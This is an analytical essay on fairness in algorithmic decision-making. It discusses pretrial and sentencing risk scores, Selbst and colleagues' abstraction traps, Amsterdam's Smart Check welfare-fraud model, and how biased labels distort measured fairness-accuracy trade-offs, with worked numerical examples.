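It is harder to tell whether a score also changes judges' values. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies two scores that Virginia courts began using at sentencing in the early 2000s. The state wanted one to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison and jail, and the other to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges still made the final sentencing decisions.

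The scores clearly influenced judges. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for an alternative to prison or jail were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, fewer than half of those who qualified got the alternative. Stevenson and Doleac also compared offenders who were eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after the change. They found that judges had shifted prison time from low-risk to high-risk offenders without reducing the total, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Over time, judges seemed to use the score less.

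Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The score raised young defendants' chance of going to prison or jail by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points, so the score moved them about a quarter of the way toward punishing by risk alone. Selbst and colleagues were right that a score can shift the balance between the purposes of punishment, but these judges mostly kept their own view of that balance.

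Their resistance also complicates the idea of accuracy. A researcher who counts every lenient sentence for a high-risk 20-year-old as a failed prediction will conclude that judges are bad at predicting crime and that an algorithm would do much better. But some of those judges may have known the risk and decided that a young person deserved another chance.

The score for sex offenders had nearly the opposite of its intended effect. It gave judges permission only to lengthen sentences, yet average sentences fell after courts adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient, much as Albright argues about Kentucky. A designer who looked only at the score could hardly have predicted this.

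They found no statewide effect on racial disparity in sentencing, though their estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. The disparity grew in the courts that responded most to the score. Black defendants had higher scores, and judges in those courts also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), likewise reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

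The score was also a weak predictor. Even under ideal conditions, the best model they could build explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. This limited what the score could achieve, as did judges' discretion.

### The trial in Dane County

Kentucky and Virginia changed their rules for everyone at once, so researchers had to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Dane County, Wisconsin, instead ran an experiment in which, for two and a half years, the court received a risk score for only half of the eligible defendants at their first appearance in custody (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). Harvard's Access to Justice Lab, which led the trial, explains that the score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history but not race or gender.

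PBS Wisconsin describes a case in which the score could matter. Eddie Armstrong faced several misdemeanor charges and had missed court once before. The court commissioner called the decision a "close call" and followed the recommendation to release him on a signature bond, which requires a promise instead of cash. Armstrong came to court two months later with no new crimes on his record, but two months after that he "broke his promise."

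One case can't show whether the score helped, and even thousands of cases present a problem. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, pointed out that researchers had studied the bias of recommendations at length while overlooking whether they help people decide better. Random assignment makes that question answerable. If the two halves are large, they contain about the same number of people who would offend if released, which leads to a simple equation:

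**change in needless detentions = change in all detentions + change in offenses by released defendants**

Suppose judges who see the score detain 20 fewer people out of 1,000, and 5 more released defendants commit at least one offense. Then 15 fewer people are jailed needlessly, although nobody can identify which 15.

A later analysis by the trial's researchers found that the recommendations did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judges with the score or with a large language model would have made the decisions less accurate. The trial covers a single county, and a better score might help more. But if showing judges a score doesn't make their decisions more accurate, a fairness rule that makes the score slightly less accurate may involve no trade-off with the accuracy of those decisions.

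A ripple effect can improve a system as well as damage it. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with child protection workers, found signs that an algorithm's score led them to pay attention to information that complemented it. In its simulations, workers and the algorithm together outperformed full automation in both efficiency and equity. Designers can't tell from the score alone whether its ripple effects will improve or damage the system.

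### Where to draw the boundary

Selbst and colleagues take their remedies from science and technology studies, which studies how societies and technologies shape each other. They borrow the sociologist John Law's idea of "heterogeneous engineering," which means planning for the people in a system along with the machines. A cell phone, for example, can't make a call without chargers, network companies, regulators and other people with phones.

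For a pretrial score, this would mean running a pilot study to see whether judges follow the score. The designers would also say whether their fairness claim covers the estimate of danger or the decision to detain. And they would prepare for the possibility that a new local government might use a tool meant to reduce the jail population to keep people in jail instead.

One objection is that context has no natural boundary. Including the judge in the model may not be enough, because a defendant's release also depends on whether he can pay the bail the judge sets. McKay describes Keith White, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. White could not pay his $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. A richer defendant with the same bail would have gone home. A model that stops at the judge's decision treats these two people alike, but including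 their wealth raises questions about wages, schools and policing, and no researcher can model all of that.

Selbst and colleagues concede that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They recommend that designers include at least one technical element and at least one social element, such as an institution, a regulation or a possible human action. Designers should also state where the boundary lies, so that others know what a guarantee of fairness covers. Even researchers who don't model human behavior can state this boundary.

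The advice is practical but incomplete, because it doesn't say which social element to include. In the example with 200 defendants, a model that included the judges would reveal the disparity, but one that added only the rules about who may see the score would not. Designers usually need evidence like Albright's to know which omission matters. A boundary can also go out of date. A guarantee that researchers tested in a Virginia court soon after it adopted the score might not have held a few years later, when judges were using the score less.

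### Can a model be unfair on its own?

Another objection is that researchers can measure a model's errors and compare them across groups without knowing anything about the court. Suppose a programmer adds two points to every black defendant's score. An auditor can tell from the scores and the records that the model now overstates black defendants' risk. Something seems to be wrong with the model even before a judge uses it.

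A defender of Selbst and colleagues could answer that the harm depends on the use, since the extra points would help black defendants if high scores brought money, as in Long's example. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the model has no fault of its own. The exaggeration is in the score, where an auditor can find it, and the designer is the one who can remove it. Studies of whole systems also depend on such measurements. To show that judges caused most of the gap in Kentucky, Albright first had to work out how much the scores alone would have caused.

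In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) nevertheless defends the stronger claim. He distinguishes two versions of the question of whether algorithms can be fair. It may be about a model's statistical properties, which are only loosely connected to what happens to people. Or it may be about the whole decision-making system, in which case studying the model cannot answer it. He proposes that researchers instead study "algorithmic bureaucracies", organizations in which officials set goals, software carries out much of the policy, and caseworkers or judges deal with individuals.

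Narayanan's best example comes from hiring. Employers use automated video interviews and personality games mainly to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centers, and rarely to hire the engineers and psychologists who build them. He thinks applicants find it demeaning to perform for a machine, and that this burden falls mostly on people with lower incomes. A standard bias audit compares the people assessed by a single tool with each other, so it can't detect a disparity between people who have to face such tools and people who don't.

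He also asks what we should think if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. People would still have reason to object to jailing defendants for crimes they have not committed, or to using scores that defendants can't understand or challenge. He thinks the focus on disparities between groups has drawn attention away from those questions.

Narayanan wants to keep fairness measures, but at best as diagnostics. He and his co-authors argued in a textbook that unequal error rates are a sign that the whole system may be discriminating, and that designers should never treat any such measure as a constraint to satisfy. This is close to Hellman's view that an unequal error ratio is a reason to investigate. It also makes the phrase "category error" look too strong, because error rates have a real, though indirect, connection with fairness if they can reveal discrimination in a system.

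### Green's substantive fairness

Drawing a wider boundary leaves open what would make a system fair. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, takes a standard from theories of equality in law and philosophy. Formal equality requires an institution to treat like cases alike when it makes a decision. Substantive equality aims to end hierarchies between social groups. Green argues that most research on algorithms pursues only formal equality, and he includes Hellman's call for more accurate predictions in that research. Like Hellman in her work on compounding injustice, he holds that even perfectly accurate predictions can pass on the effects of past injustice.

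In Green's view, the conflict between fairness measures is so troubling only because an oppressed group is more likely to have a certain trait and the institution also punishes people who have it. Reformers can change either condition. His "relational" response reduces the disparity before anyone makes a decision. In college admissions, that would mean sharing school funding more equally, so that grades differ less by race. The "structural" response reduces the harm that follows a decision, which here would mean creating more good careers for people without degrees, so that a rejection does less damage.

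Mayson's proposal to answer a high risk score with support instead of jail is a structural response. In the example with 200 defendants, judges needlessly jailed 33 black defendants and 24 white ones. If the court had given these people free rides to their hearings instead, it would have made the same number of mistakes with the same racial disparity, but the mistakes would have been 57 unnecessary rides.

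Green calls this an escape from the impossibility of fairness, though neither response contradicts the theorems. If reforms made the base rates equal, the conflict between fairness measures would disappear, as Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledged. If the base rates remained different and only the harm shrank, the measures would still conflict, but the choice between them would have smaller consequences. Researchers who treat jail and release as the only options can't discover either possibility, which is a good reason to accept Green's criticism of their approach.

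His standard is also more controversial than it may appear, because some people think an institution has done enough if it treats like cases alike. The two responses work at different speeds, too. A county could replace jail with rides and reminders within months, at least for defendants whose main risk is missing court. Better schools might take a generation to change the base rates, and until then judges will need a threshold for the defendants they consider too dangerous to release.

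## Formal definitions, reuse and the option not to build

People can agree on where to draw the boundary of a system and still disagree about what would make it fair. Most computer scientists who study fairness settle this by choosing a formula, such as equal error rates. Selbst and colleagues describe fairness as procedural, contextual and contestable, and they say researchers fall into the "formalism trap" when they treat a formula as the whole meaning of fairness.

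### Why mathematics cannot choose

Chouldechova's equation shows that formulas for fairness can conflict, but no proof determines which one to give up. That choice depends on how each kind of mistake affects people.

Selbst and colleagues compare a program that screens résumés with a risk score used in court. If the program wrongly passes an applicant, the employer conducts one unnecessary interview. If it wrongly rejects an applicant, that person loses the chance at the job, so wrong rejections matter more. (One sentence in the paper says the reverse, but the paper's reasons support this reading.) In court, a false positive can keep someone in jail who would have stayed out of trouble, so Selbst and colleagues would worry most about unequal false positive rates there. Someone who disagreed would have to argue about the harms of jail and crime, which algebra can't settle.

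The authors also doubt that any formula could capture fairness. One reason is that fairness depends partly on procedure. An employer can legally fire a woman for stealing but not because of her sex, though she loses her job either way. Most fairness formulas compare outcomes, so they can't distinguish the two cases.

The paper cites Hellman's 2008 book, *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, to argue that context matters too. Hellman argues that people usually use "discrimination" to mean wrongful discrimination. Institutions sort people all the time, and only the surrounding culture determines which kinds of sorting are wrong. It would be odd for a theater to send left-handed people to a side door, but sending black people there would insult them because of what such doors have meant. A formula that compares how often each group uses the main entrance would give the same result in both cases.

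People contest what fairness requires, and the answer changes with elections, court cases and social movements. Selbst and colleagues argue that a designer who fixes one answer in code takes a side without any public process. American agencies have retreated from disparate-impact rules since 2025, which shows how quickly an official answer can change.

### The four-fifths rule

A rule of thumb from American employment law shows what a formula can lose. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, issued a guideline for comparing the share of applicants an employer selects from each group. A low ratio suggests a disparate impact:

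**selection rate of the less successful group ÷ selection rate of the more successful group < 0.8**

If an employer hires 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is .30/.50, or .6. Michael Feldman and his co-authors turned this guideline into a formal measure of bias, which they called disparate impact.

In a lawsuit, the ratio is only the first step. The employer can reply that its test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused to use an equally effective but less discriminatory test. A fire department with a ratio of .6 might win if its test measured whether applicants could carry a hose up a ladder and lose if it measured their knowledge of golf, even though the formula treats the two tests alike.

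The formula also leaves out whether an equally effective and less discriminatory test existed, which is the part of the inquiry that bears most directly on the fairness-accuracy trade-off. To decide this, a court has to ask whether the employer faced a trade-off at all, and it can't determine that from selection rates.

Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that the guideline is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it flags some harmless practices while missing some harmful ones. A small employer that hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women fails with a ratio of .6, but a gap of two people could easily be chance. A large employer that hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women passes with .82, although a gap of 900 is almost certainly not due to chance.

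Raghavan and Kim also warn that designers can game such a test once it becomes a goal. The employer who hired 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women could advertise to unqualified men. If 40 more men applied and it rejected them all, it would have hired 36% of the men, and the ratio would rise to .84 without improving any woman's chances. They still see a role for these tests and recommend combining them with other measures, because someone building a model has information that a court reviewing past decisions lacks.

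### What a formula reveals

Selbst and colleagues don't reject mathematics. They borrow their remedy from Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who studied how societies settle on one version of a new technology. Different groups want different things from it at first, but eventually one version wins, often because powerful people backed it, and the debate ends. Pinch and Bijker call this closure. The danger with fairness is that designers will agree on a formula and then consider any system that satisfies it fair.

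To prevent this, the paper advises designers to ask whose problem each definition solves and to listen to the people a tool will judge. A court could use a model that people can interpret and let defense lawyers challenge its results before the judge. Designers should also keep their value judgments visible, so that others can revise the tool when circumstances change.

That last recommendation contains the best reply to the formalism trap. A judge can detain a defendant without telling anyone how she weighs a needless jail stay against a crime, but a county that sets a threshold of .5 has in effect declared the two mistakes equally bad. Anyone who disagrees can propose another number. Without formal definitions, nobody could have proved that ProPublica and Northpointe were asking for incompatible things.

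But a formula shows only the choices that appear in it, not how officials decided which past cases to label as fraud or crime. Publishing the formula also does little for people who have no power to change it.

### When a fair model moves

A system carefully modeled on the judges, rules and population of one court may not suit another. Overlooking this is the portability trap. Programmers learn to value code that works anywhere, and machine learning reinforces the habit by classifying problems by their form. To a programmer, predicting rearrest, loan default and poor job performance are all the same task, so one method seems to fit all three. Selbst and colleagues mention a well-regarded paper that describes a "fair wrapper" for any classifier.

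Such a module can fail. Suppose a test for lung disease also reacts to harmless dust. In one town, 10% of healthy Greens and 10% of healthy Blues have dust in their lungs, so the test has the same false positive rate for both groups. In the next town, many Blues work in a quarry, and 30% of healthy Blues have dusty lungs, while the figure for healthy Greens is still 10%. There, the test's false positive rate is three times as high for Blues as for Greens.

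Statisticians call this a distribution shift, and with enough data from the second town they may be able to correct for it. The authors think this correction isn't enough, because a context includes more than its data. If one county responds to a high score with a reminder call and another with jail, the same error rates do very different harm. They cite the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for its electricity.

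While most researchers relied on the same data, they could not easily test whether a model that was fair in one setting would be fair in another. Ding, Hardt and colleagues reported in *Retiring Adult* (2021) that hundreds of papers had used a single dataset from a 1994 census survey, whose quirks limited how far the findings applied elsewhere. They replaced it with datasets on income, employment, health, transportation and housing that covered every American state and several years, so researchers could train a model on one state or year and test it on another. *Context matters for fairness* (2022), a case study of moving models between states, noted that earlier studies that used the new data to examine people who belong to several groups at once had ignored distribution shift.

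Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in medicine, reported in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on images from Spain, Vietnam and elsewhere in the United States. They measured how often the models missed illness in patients of different ages, races and sexes.

In Boston, ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had false negative rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Several correction methods closed that gap, and the models still ranked patients about as well. But some other measures got worse. For example, among models that classified X-rays as normal or not, those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

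Models that ranked patients well in Boston generally did so in other places, but models that were fair in Boston were not as reliably fair elsewhere. The researchers looked at 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. In 5 of them, the fairer a model was in Boston, the less fair it tended to be elsewhere. In 3 more, fairness in Boston only weakly predicted fairness elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues found that the models that stayed fair were often those that encoded the least information about patients' age, race and sex. This complicates Hellman's proposal to put racial groups on separate tracks. How much a drug arrest reveals about a black defendant depends on how closely the local police watch black neighborhoods. A model that learned this in one county could be wrong about defendants in the next, so separate tracks would need new testing wherever a court adopted them.

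Engineers have tried to build models that stay fair in new settings. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, added artificial images of underrepresented patients and conditions to the training data. This can help if a model fails because its training data included too few patients of some kind, but not if a hospital uses the model's output differently. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, a review from April 2026, notes that models trained at one center often exploit local peculiarities such as the type of scanner. Most of the studies it covers still report only overall performance, so their readers can't tell whether a model is fair even at the center where it was trained.

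Selbst and colleagues recommend that designers describe the intended uses and limits of their code, and assume that any tool they borrow will need changes, even one labeled "fair." This is sensible, but they also predict that designing for portability will "almost always" destroy fairness, and the medical evidence is more encouraging. In half of the 16 combinations, fairness in Boston was a reasonable guide to fairness elsewhere. Reuse can also help a small county that is unable to build a good tool of its own, and the county can test a borrowed one on local cases before relying on it.

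### Whether to build at all

Researchers who rely on local testing and careful documentation still assume that somebody will build a model. Researchers fall into the solutionism trap when they fail to recognize that the best solution may not involve technology. They start with a model and widen the frame step by step to include judges, rules and defendants. Each step may improve the model, but they never ask whether to build one. A search for the fairest or most accurate model only compares models, so it can't show that having none would be better.

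Selbst and colleagues think designers should be especially reluctant to build in two situations. In one, people disagree about what fairness means or keep changing their minds, so any definition in the code will soon be out of date. In the other, the social setting is too complex to model, and rough approximations may do as much harm as good.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" recommends considering the traps in reverse order, starting with whether to build a system at all. Before designing a pretrial risk score, researchers should compare it with what judges already do and with policies that would make a score unnecessary, such as releasing people charged with nonviolent crimes by default. If the law requires a score, as Pennsylvania's does at sentencing, designers can move on to the other traps.

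Some critics would skip the comparison. Amnesty International wants a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms and wants public bodies to stop using them immediately (van Trigt, 2026). Van Trigt adds that there is strikingly little evidence that such algorithms work.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested both positions when it tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications. In June 2025 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reproduces the main story.

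Amsterdam began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019. That year, news broke that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to do better and, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), aimed to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since recipients must repay any money they were not entitled to. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of faulty applications. It projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

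Normally a caseworker reads each application and refers suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check would replace the caseworker's initial screening. Its designers trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. They left out nationality, sex and age. The model flagged anyone with a score above .56.

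The city also had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version of the model on four measures:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
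| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three. The city chose the third measure, which it called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

The choice matters because these figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had done nothing that called for an investigation. If the city had wrongly flagged the same share of each whole group, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have been about 1.3 times as likely as a blameless Dutch one to face a needless investigation. Critics can calculate this only because Amsterdam stated its formula and shared its data, and this supports the reply to the formalism trap.

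In May 2022 the city found that the model was biased according to the measure the city had chosen. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men.

The designers responded by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and they did the reverse among cases that had not. On test data, this nearly eliminated the gap between nationalities. But the groups now differed more in how often a flag was wrong, and the model's bias against full-time parents grew. Lighthouse Reports calls the conflict between measures mathematically guaranteed. That overstates the theorems, because a sufficiently accurate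 model would have narrowed both gaps.

The city's own tests suggested that the corrected model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the tool's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, claimed that the tool treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry still included that claim in September 2025, although it listed the tool as out of use.

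Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, had persuaded the city to use fewer facts and drop age. But in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study that recommends involving vulnerable groups in designing such systems. Amsterdam involved them only as advisers, and it went ahead with the experiment despite the council's objection.

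In 2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Investigations probably rose because the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A model built from one set of people failed on another, which is the portability trap within a single city. A higher threshold would have led to fewer investigations, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain than the increase in investigations.

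Some of the difference may have been due to chance. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of everyone, a 22% difference would mean that it wrongly flagged 132 women and 108 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, stopped the project in late November 2023, although the project manager had wanted another year to improve the model. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

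### Was the human process fairer?

Stopping the project meant going back to caseworkers. The city had run the same test on their decisions while training the model, and found evidence that they were biased too.

| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Corrected model, test data | Little difference | Men |
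| Corrected model, pilot | Dutch | Women |

The main objection to the solutionism trap is that refusing to build a model leaves the existing process in place, and that process may be worse. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that ending it was "a bit like no decision," because the old process was biased as well. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents.

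In Amsterdam the objection succeeds only in part. In the pilot, the model's mistakes were biased in the same directions as the caseworkers' had been, so it offered no clear gain in fairness. It also triggered more investigations without finding a larger share of faulty applications, so it wrongly flagged more people. Given those results, the city was right to stop, even though caseworkers were biased. A direct comparison of the model with caseworkers would have been better evidence. In the Pulitzer Center's version of the story, staff reviewed the same applications during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old screening, which made a comparison impossible.

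The bias test of the caseworkers is also weaker than it looks, because city employees decided which applicants had been wrongly flagged. If those employees judged one group more harshly, they would have recorded some needless investigations of that group as justified.

Officials at another Dutch agency may have done something similar. Gore-Langton reported in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (October 2026) on an internal analysis of 1,682 files from the fraud unit of UWV, the national benefits agency. In the region that includes Amsterdam, people with non-Dutch surnames made up 44% of the files but received 74% of the fines, about 3.6 times as many per file as everyone else. The figures don't show whether the cases were equally serious, and the agency never did the further research the analysis recommended. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that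 people are fairer than models.

Chen's complaint is strongest on measurement. Amsterdam tested its caseworkers for bias because it was building a model, and after the project ended it repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. In a 2024 draft letter, the city government, Gemeente Amsterdam, listed the existing safeguards: a second employee checks every decision on an application, and staff can take a course on working without prejudice. Neither would reveal a pattern of bias across thousands of cases. The city could look for one without an algorithm by having a separate team recheck a random sample of applications, including some that caseworkers had not flagged.

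Selbst and colleagues can accept most of this objection, since they tell researchers to compare a proposed tool with the existing human process. The objection is stronger against a general ban, which would rule out a model even where it did better in a fair comparison.

The comparison should also include changes to policy. The same draft letter promised lower fines and a sharper distinction between deliberate abuse and honest mistakes. Like Green's structural response, this makes errors less harmful whoever makes them, although the city complains that national law requires it to punish people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised Amsterdam against Smart Check, asked why the city didn't instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. That model would make mistakes too, but a false positive might mean only an unnecessary letter.

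## Whether the trade-off comes from how the problem was set up

Before designers can measure a conflict between fairness and accuracy, they have to decide which records to trust, what to predict, which facts to use and what the institution can do with the result. Different decisions might produce a different conflict, or none. This suggests an argument in four steps:

1. Anyone who measures a trade-off does so for a particular choice of labels, target, inputs and possible actions.
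2. Designers often get these choices wrong, or could reasonably have made others.
3. Better choices often shrink the conflict or remove it.
4. Many reported trade-offs therefore come from how designers set up the problem.

Selbst and colleagues hardly discuss the trade-off, so this is an inference from their paper, mainly from their warning about models that leave out the system around them.

The first step is secure, because the proof that a fairness rule can't raise accuracy holds only while labels, target and inputs stay the same. Kinney points out that calculating accuracy requires first defining a "ground truth function," which gives the right answer for each case. Equal false negative rates depend on the same function, so a mistake in it distorts the measurement of fairness as well as accuracy. The third step is the most open to doubt, because a better choice of labels or target doesn't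 always reduce the conflict.

### False records

Suppose a court handles 100 defendants from the east side of a city and 100 from the west side, and 40 in each group reoffend. The police also wrongly record 20 other west-side defendants as having reoffended, so the records show 60 reoffenders in the west and 40 in the east.

| Model | Accuracy on the records | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 100% | 90% |
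| Flags only the 40 real reoffenders in each group | 90% | 100% |
| Flags everyone recorded in the east and a random 40 of the 60 recorded in the west | 90% | 87% |

When accuracy is measured against the records, replacing the copying model with the correct one looks like a trade-off. The city gains demographic parity, since the correct model flags 40 people in each group, but accuracy appears to fall by ten points when it actually rises by ten.

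Error rates are misleading here too. According to the records, the copying model makes no mistakes and so has perfect error rate balance. The correct model seems to miss a third of the reoffenders from the west side and none from the east side. An auditor who trusted the records would reject the correct model as less accurate and, by this measure, less fair.

The random model shows why false records don't guarantee that a fairness rule will help. Demographic parity determines how many people to flag, but not which ones. If the designers satisfy it by dropping 20 of the 60 west siders at random, they drop about 7 innocent people and 13 real reoffenders, and real accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. When a fairness rule makes a model stop flagging some people, the result is:

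**change in correct predictions = innocent people no longer flagged − reoffenders no longer flagged**

Real accuracy rises only if more than half of the 20 people were innocent. A model usually drops the people with the lowest scores, so the outcome depends on whether the false records are concentrated among them.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), of Oracle Labs, tested this by simulation in *Unlocking Fairness*. They criticized researchers for accepting label bias as a reason to build fairer models and then evaluating those models on the same biased labels. In one experiment, they treated the rearrest records in the COMPAS data as the truth, removed some cases so that both groups had the same rearrest rate, and then added false labels that depended on group membership. They trained models on the altered labels and evaluated them on both the altered and the original labels. They measured fairness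 by the ratio of the groups' selection rates, and performance by the F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed cases, instead of accuracy.

The fairer models scored worse on the biased labels but better on the original ones, where their advantage grew as the researchers added more false labels to the biased set. When the researchers kept the real difference in rearrest rates, fairness lowered the score when there was little label bias and raised it only once the bias was large enough.

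Wick and colleagues admit that their claim can look circular, since they assume that the truth is fair and then find that fair models are closer to it. They answer that a model that guesses at random is also fair, so the result was not guaranteed. That is correct, but the result still depends heavily on the assumption that the groups are equal, and they leave practitioners to decide whether it applies. A reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), in comments posted by NeurIPS, objected that the experiments used synthetic data.

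*ABCFair* (2024) partly answers the reviewer. It used a real dataset on school performance that has both a biased and an unbiased label for the same pupils. Models trained on the biased labels showed the usual trade-off when the researchers tested them on those labels, but accuracy rose with fairness when they tested them on the unbiased labels. The methods that lost the least accuracy for a given gain in fairness on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a designer who chose a method by its performance on the biased labels could choose badly. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, although it comes from a single dataset.

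False records can also create a conflict between fairness measures. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, study scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They add up two kinds of unfairness, miscalibration within groups and imbalance in errors between groups, each with suitable weights, and prove that for yes-or-no outcomes:

**total unfairness = mean squared error × difference in group prevalence**

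The last term compares a group's share of the people who have the outcome with its share of those who don't. In reality, west siders make up half of the reoffenders and half of everyone else, so the difference is zero and a score could be fair in both ways without being perfect. In the records, they make up 60% of the reoffenders and 40% of everyone else, so the difference is 0.2 and any imperfect score must be unfair in at least one way.

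Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are best seen as complements, since a smaller error leaves less unfairness to distribute. Their mathematical identity supports this for total unfairness, but one part of the total can grow even as the total shrinks. Error rates sometimes rose in this way when Di Bello and Gong added facts to their models.

### When a fairness rule repairs the damage

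Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under some conditions, the equal opportunity rule leads a computer to the correct model even when it is trained only on false records. This fairness rule requires equal false negative rates but allows false positive rates to differ.

Suppose an employer has tried out 300 people from group A and 100 from group B. Half of each group passed a skills test, and 80% of those who passed did good work, compared with 20% of those who failed. But managers recorded half of the good workers in group B as bad. Of the 50 people in group B who passed the test, 40 did good work, but the records show only 20. That is less than half, so a computer choosing the rule that best fits the records will reject everyone in group B.

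| Rule | Accuracy on the records | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hire the As who passed and no Bs | 78.8% | 72.5% |
| Hire everyone who passed | 76.3% | 80% |

Equal opportunity rules out the first of these policies because it would hire 80% of the As recorded as good and none of the Bs recorded as good. To reject all Bs and still satisfy the rule, the employer would have to reject all As too, which would fit the records very badly because there are so many good As. Hiring everyone who passed satisfies the rule. The managers' mistakes were unrelated to the test, so the 25 Bs still recorded as good are a fair sample of the 50 who were actually good, and 80% of them passed, the same share as among the As.

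Equalized odds would not work, because it also requires equal false positive rates. According to the records, hiring everyone who passed means hiring 20% of the bad As and 40% of the bad Bs. Of the 30 Bs hired despite being recorded as bad, 20 are good workers whom managers marked down. This isn't in the records, so equalized odds would rule out hiring everyone who passed, which is the correct policy. A designer who chose this stricter measure to be fairer would get a worse result for everyone.

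Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity is also inadequate when labels are wrong. In this example, however, it would lead to the correct policy, because half of each group passed the test and the false reviews don't change that. Demographic parity fails when good Bs are missing from the data. In one of their examples, half of each group is good, but half of the good Bs are missing from the records. The correct policy would then select half of the recorded As and only a third of the recorded Bs.

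An employer could instead give more weight to the Bs recorded as good, until good workers made up the same share of both groups. This works if the records have only false reviews or only missing people, but it can fail when they have both. Suppose 100 of 400 Bs are good. If 200 of the bad ones are missing from the records and managers have wrongly rated 50 of the good ones as bad, then 50 of the 200 Bs on record are rated good. That is still a quarter, so an employer comparing the groups' shares would see nothing to correct.

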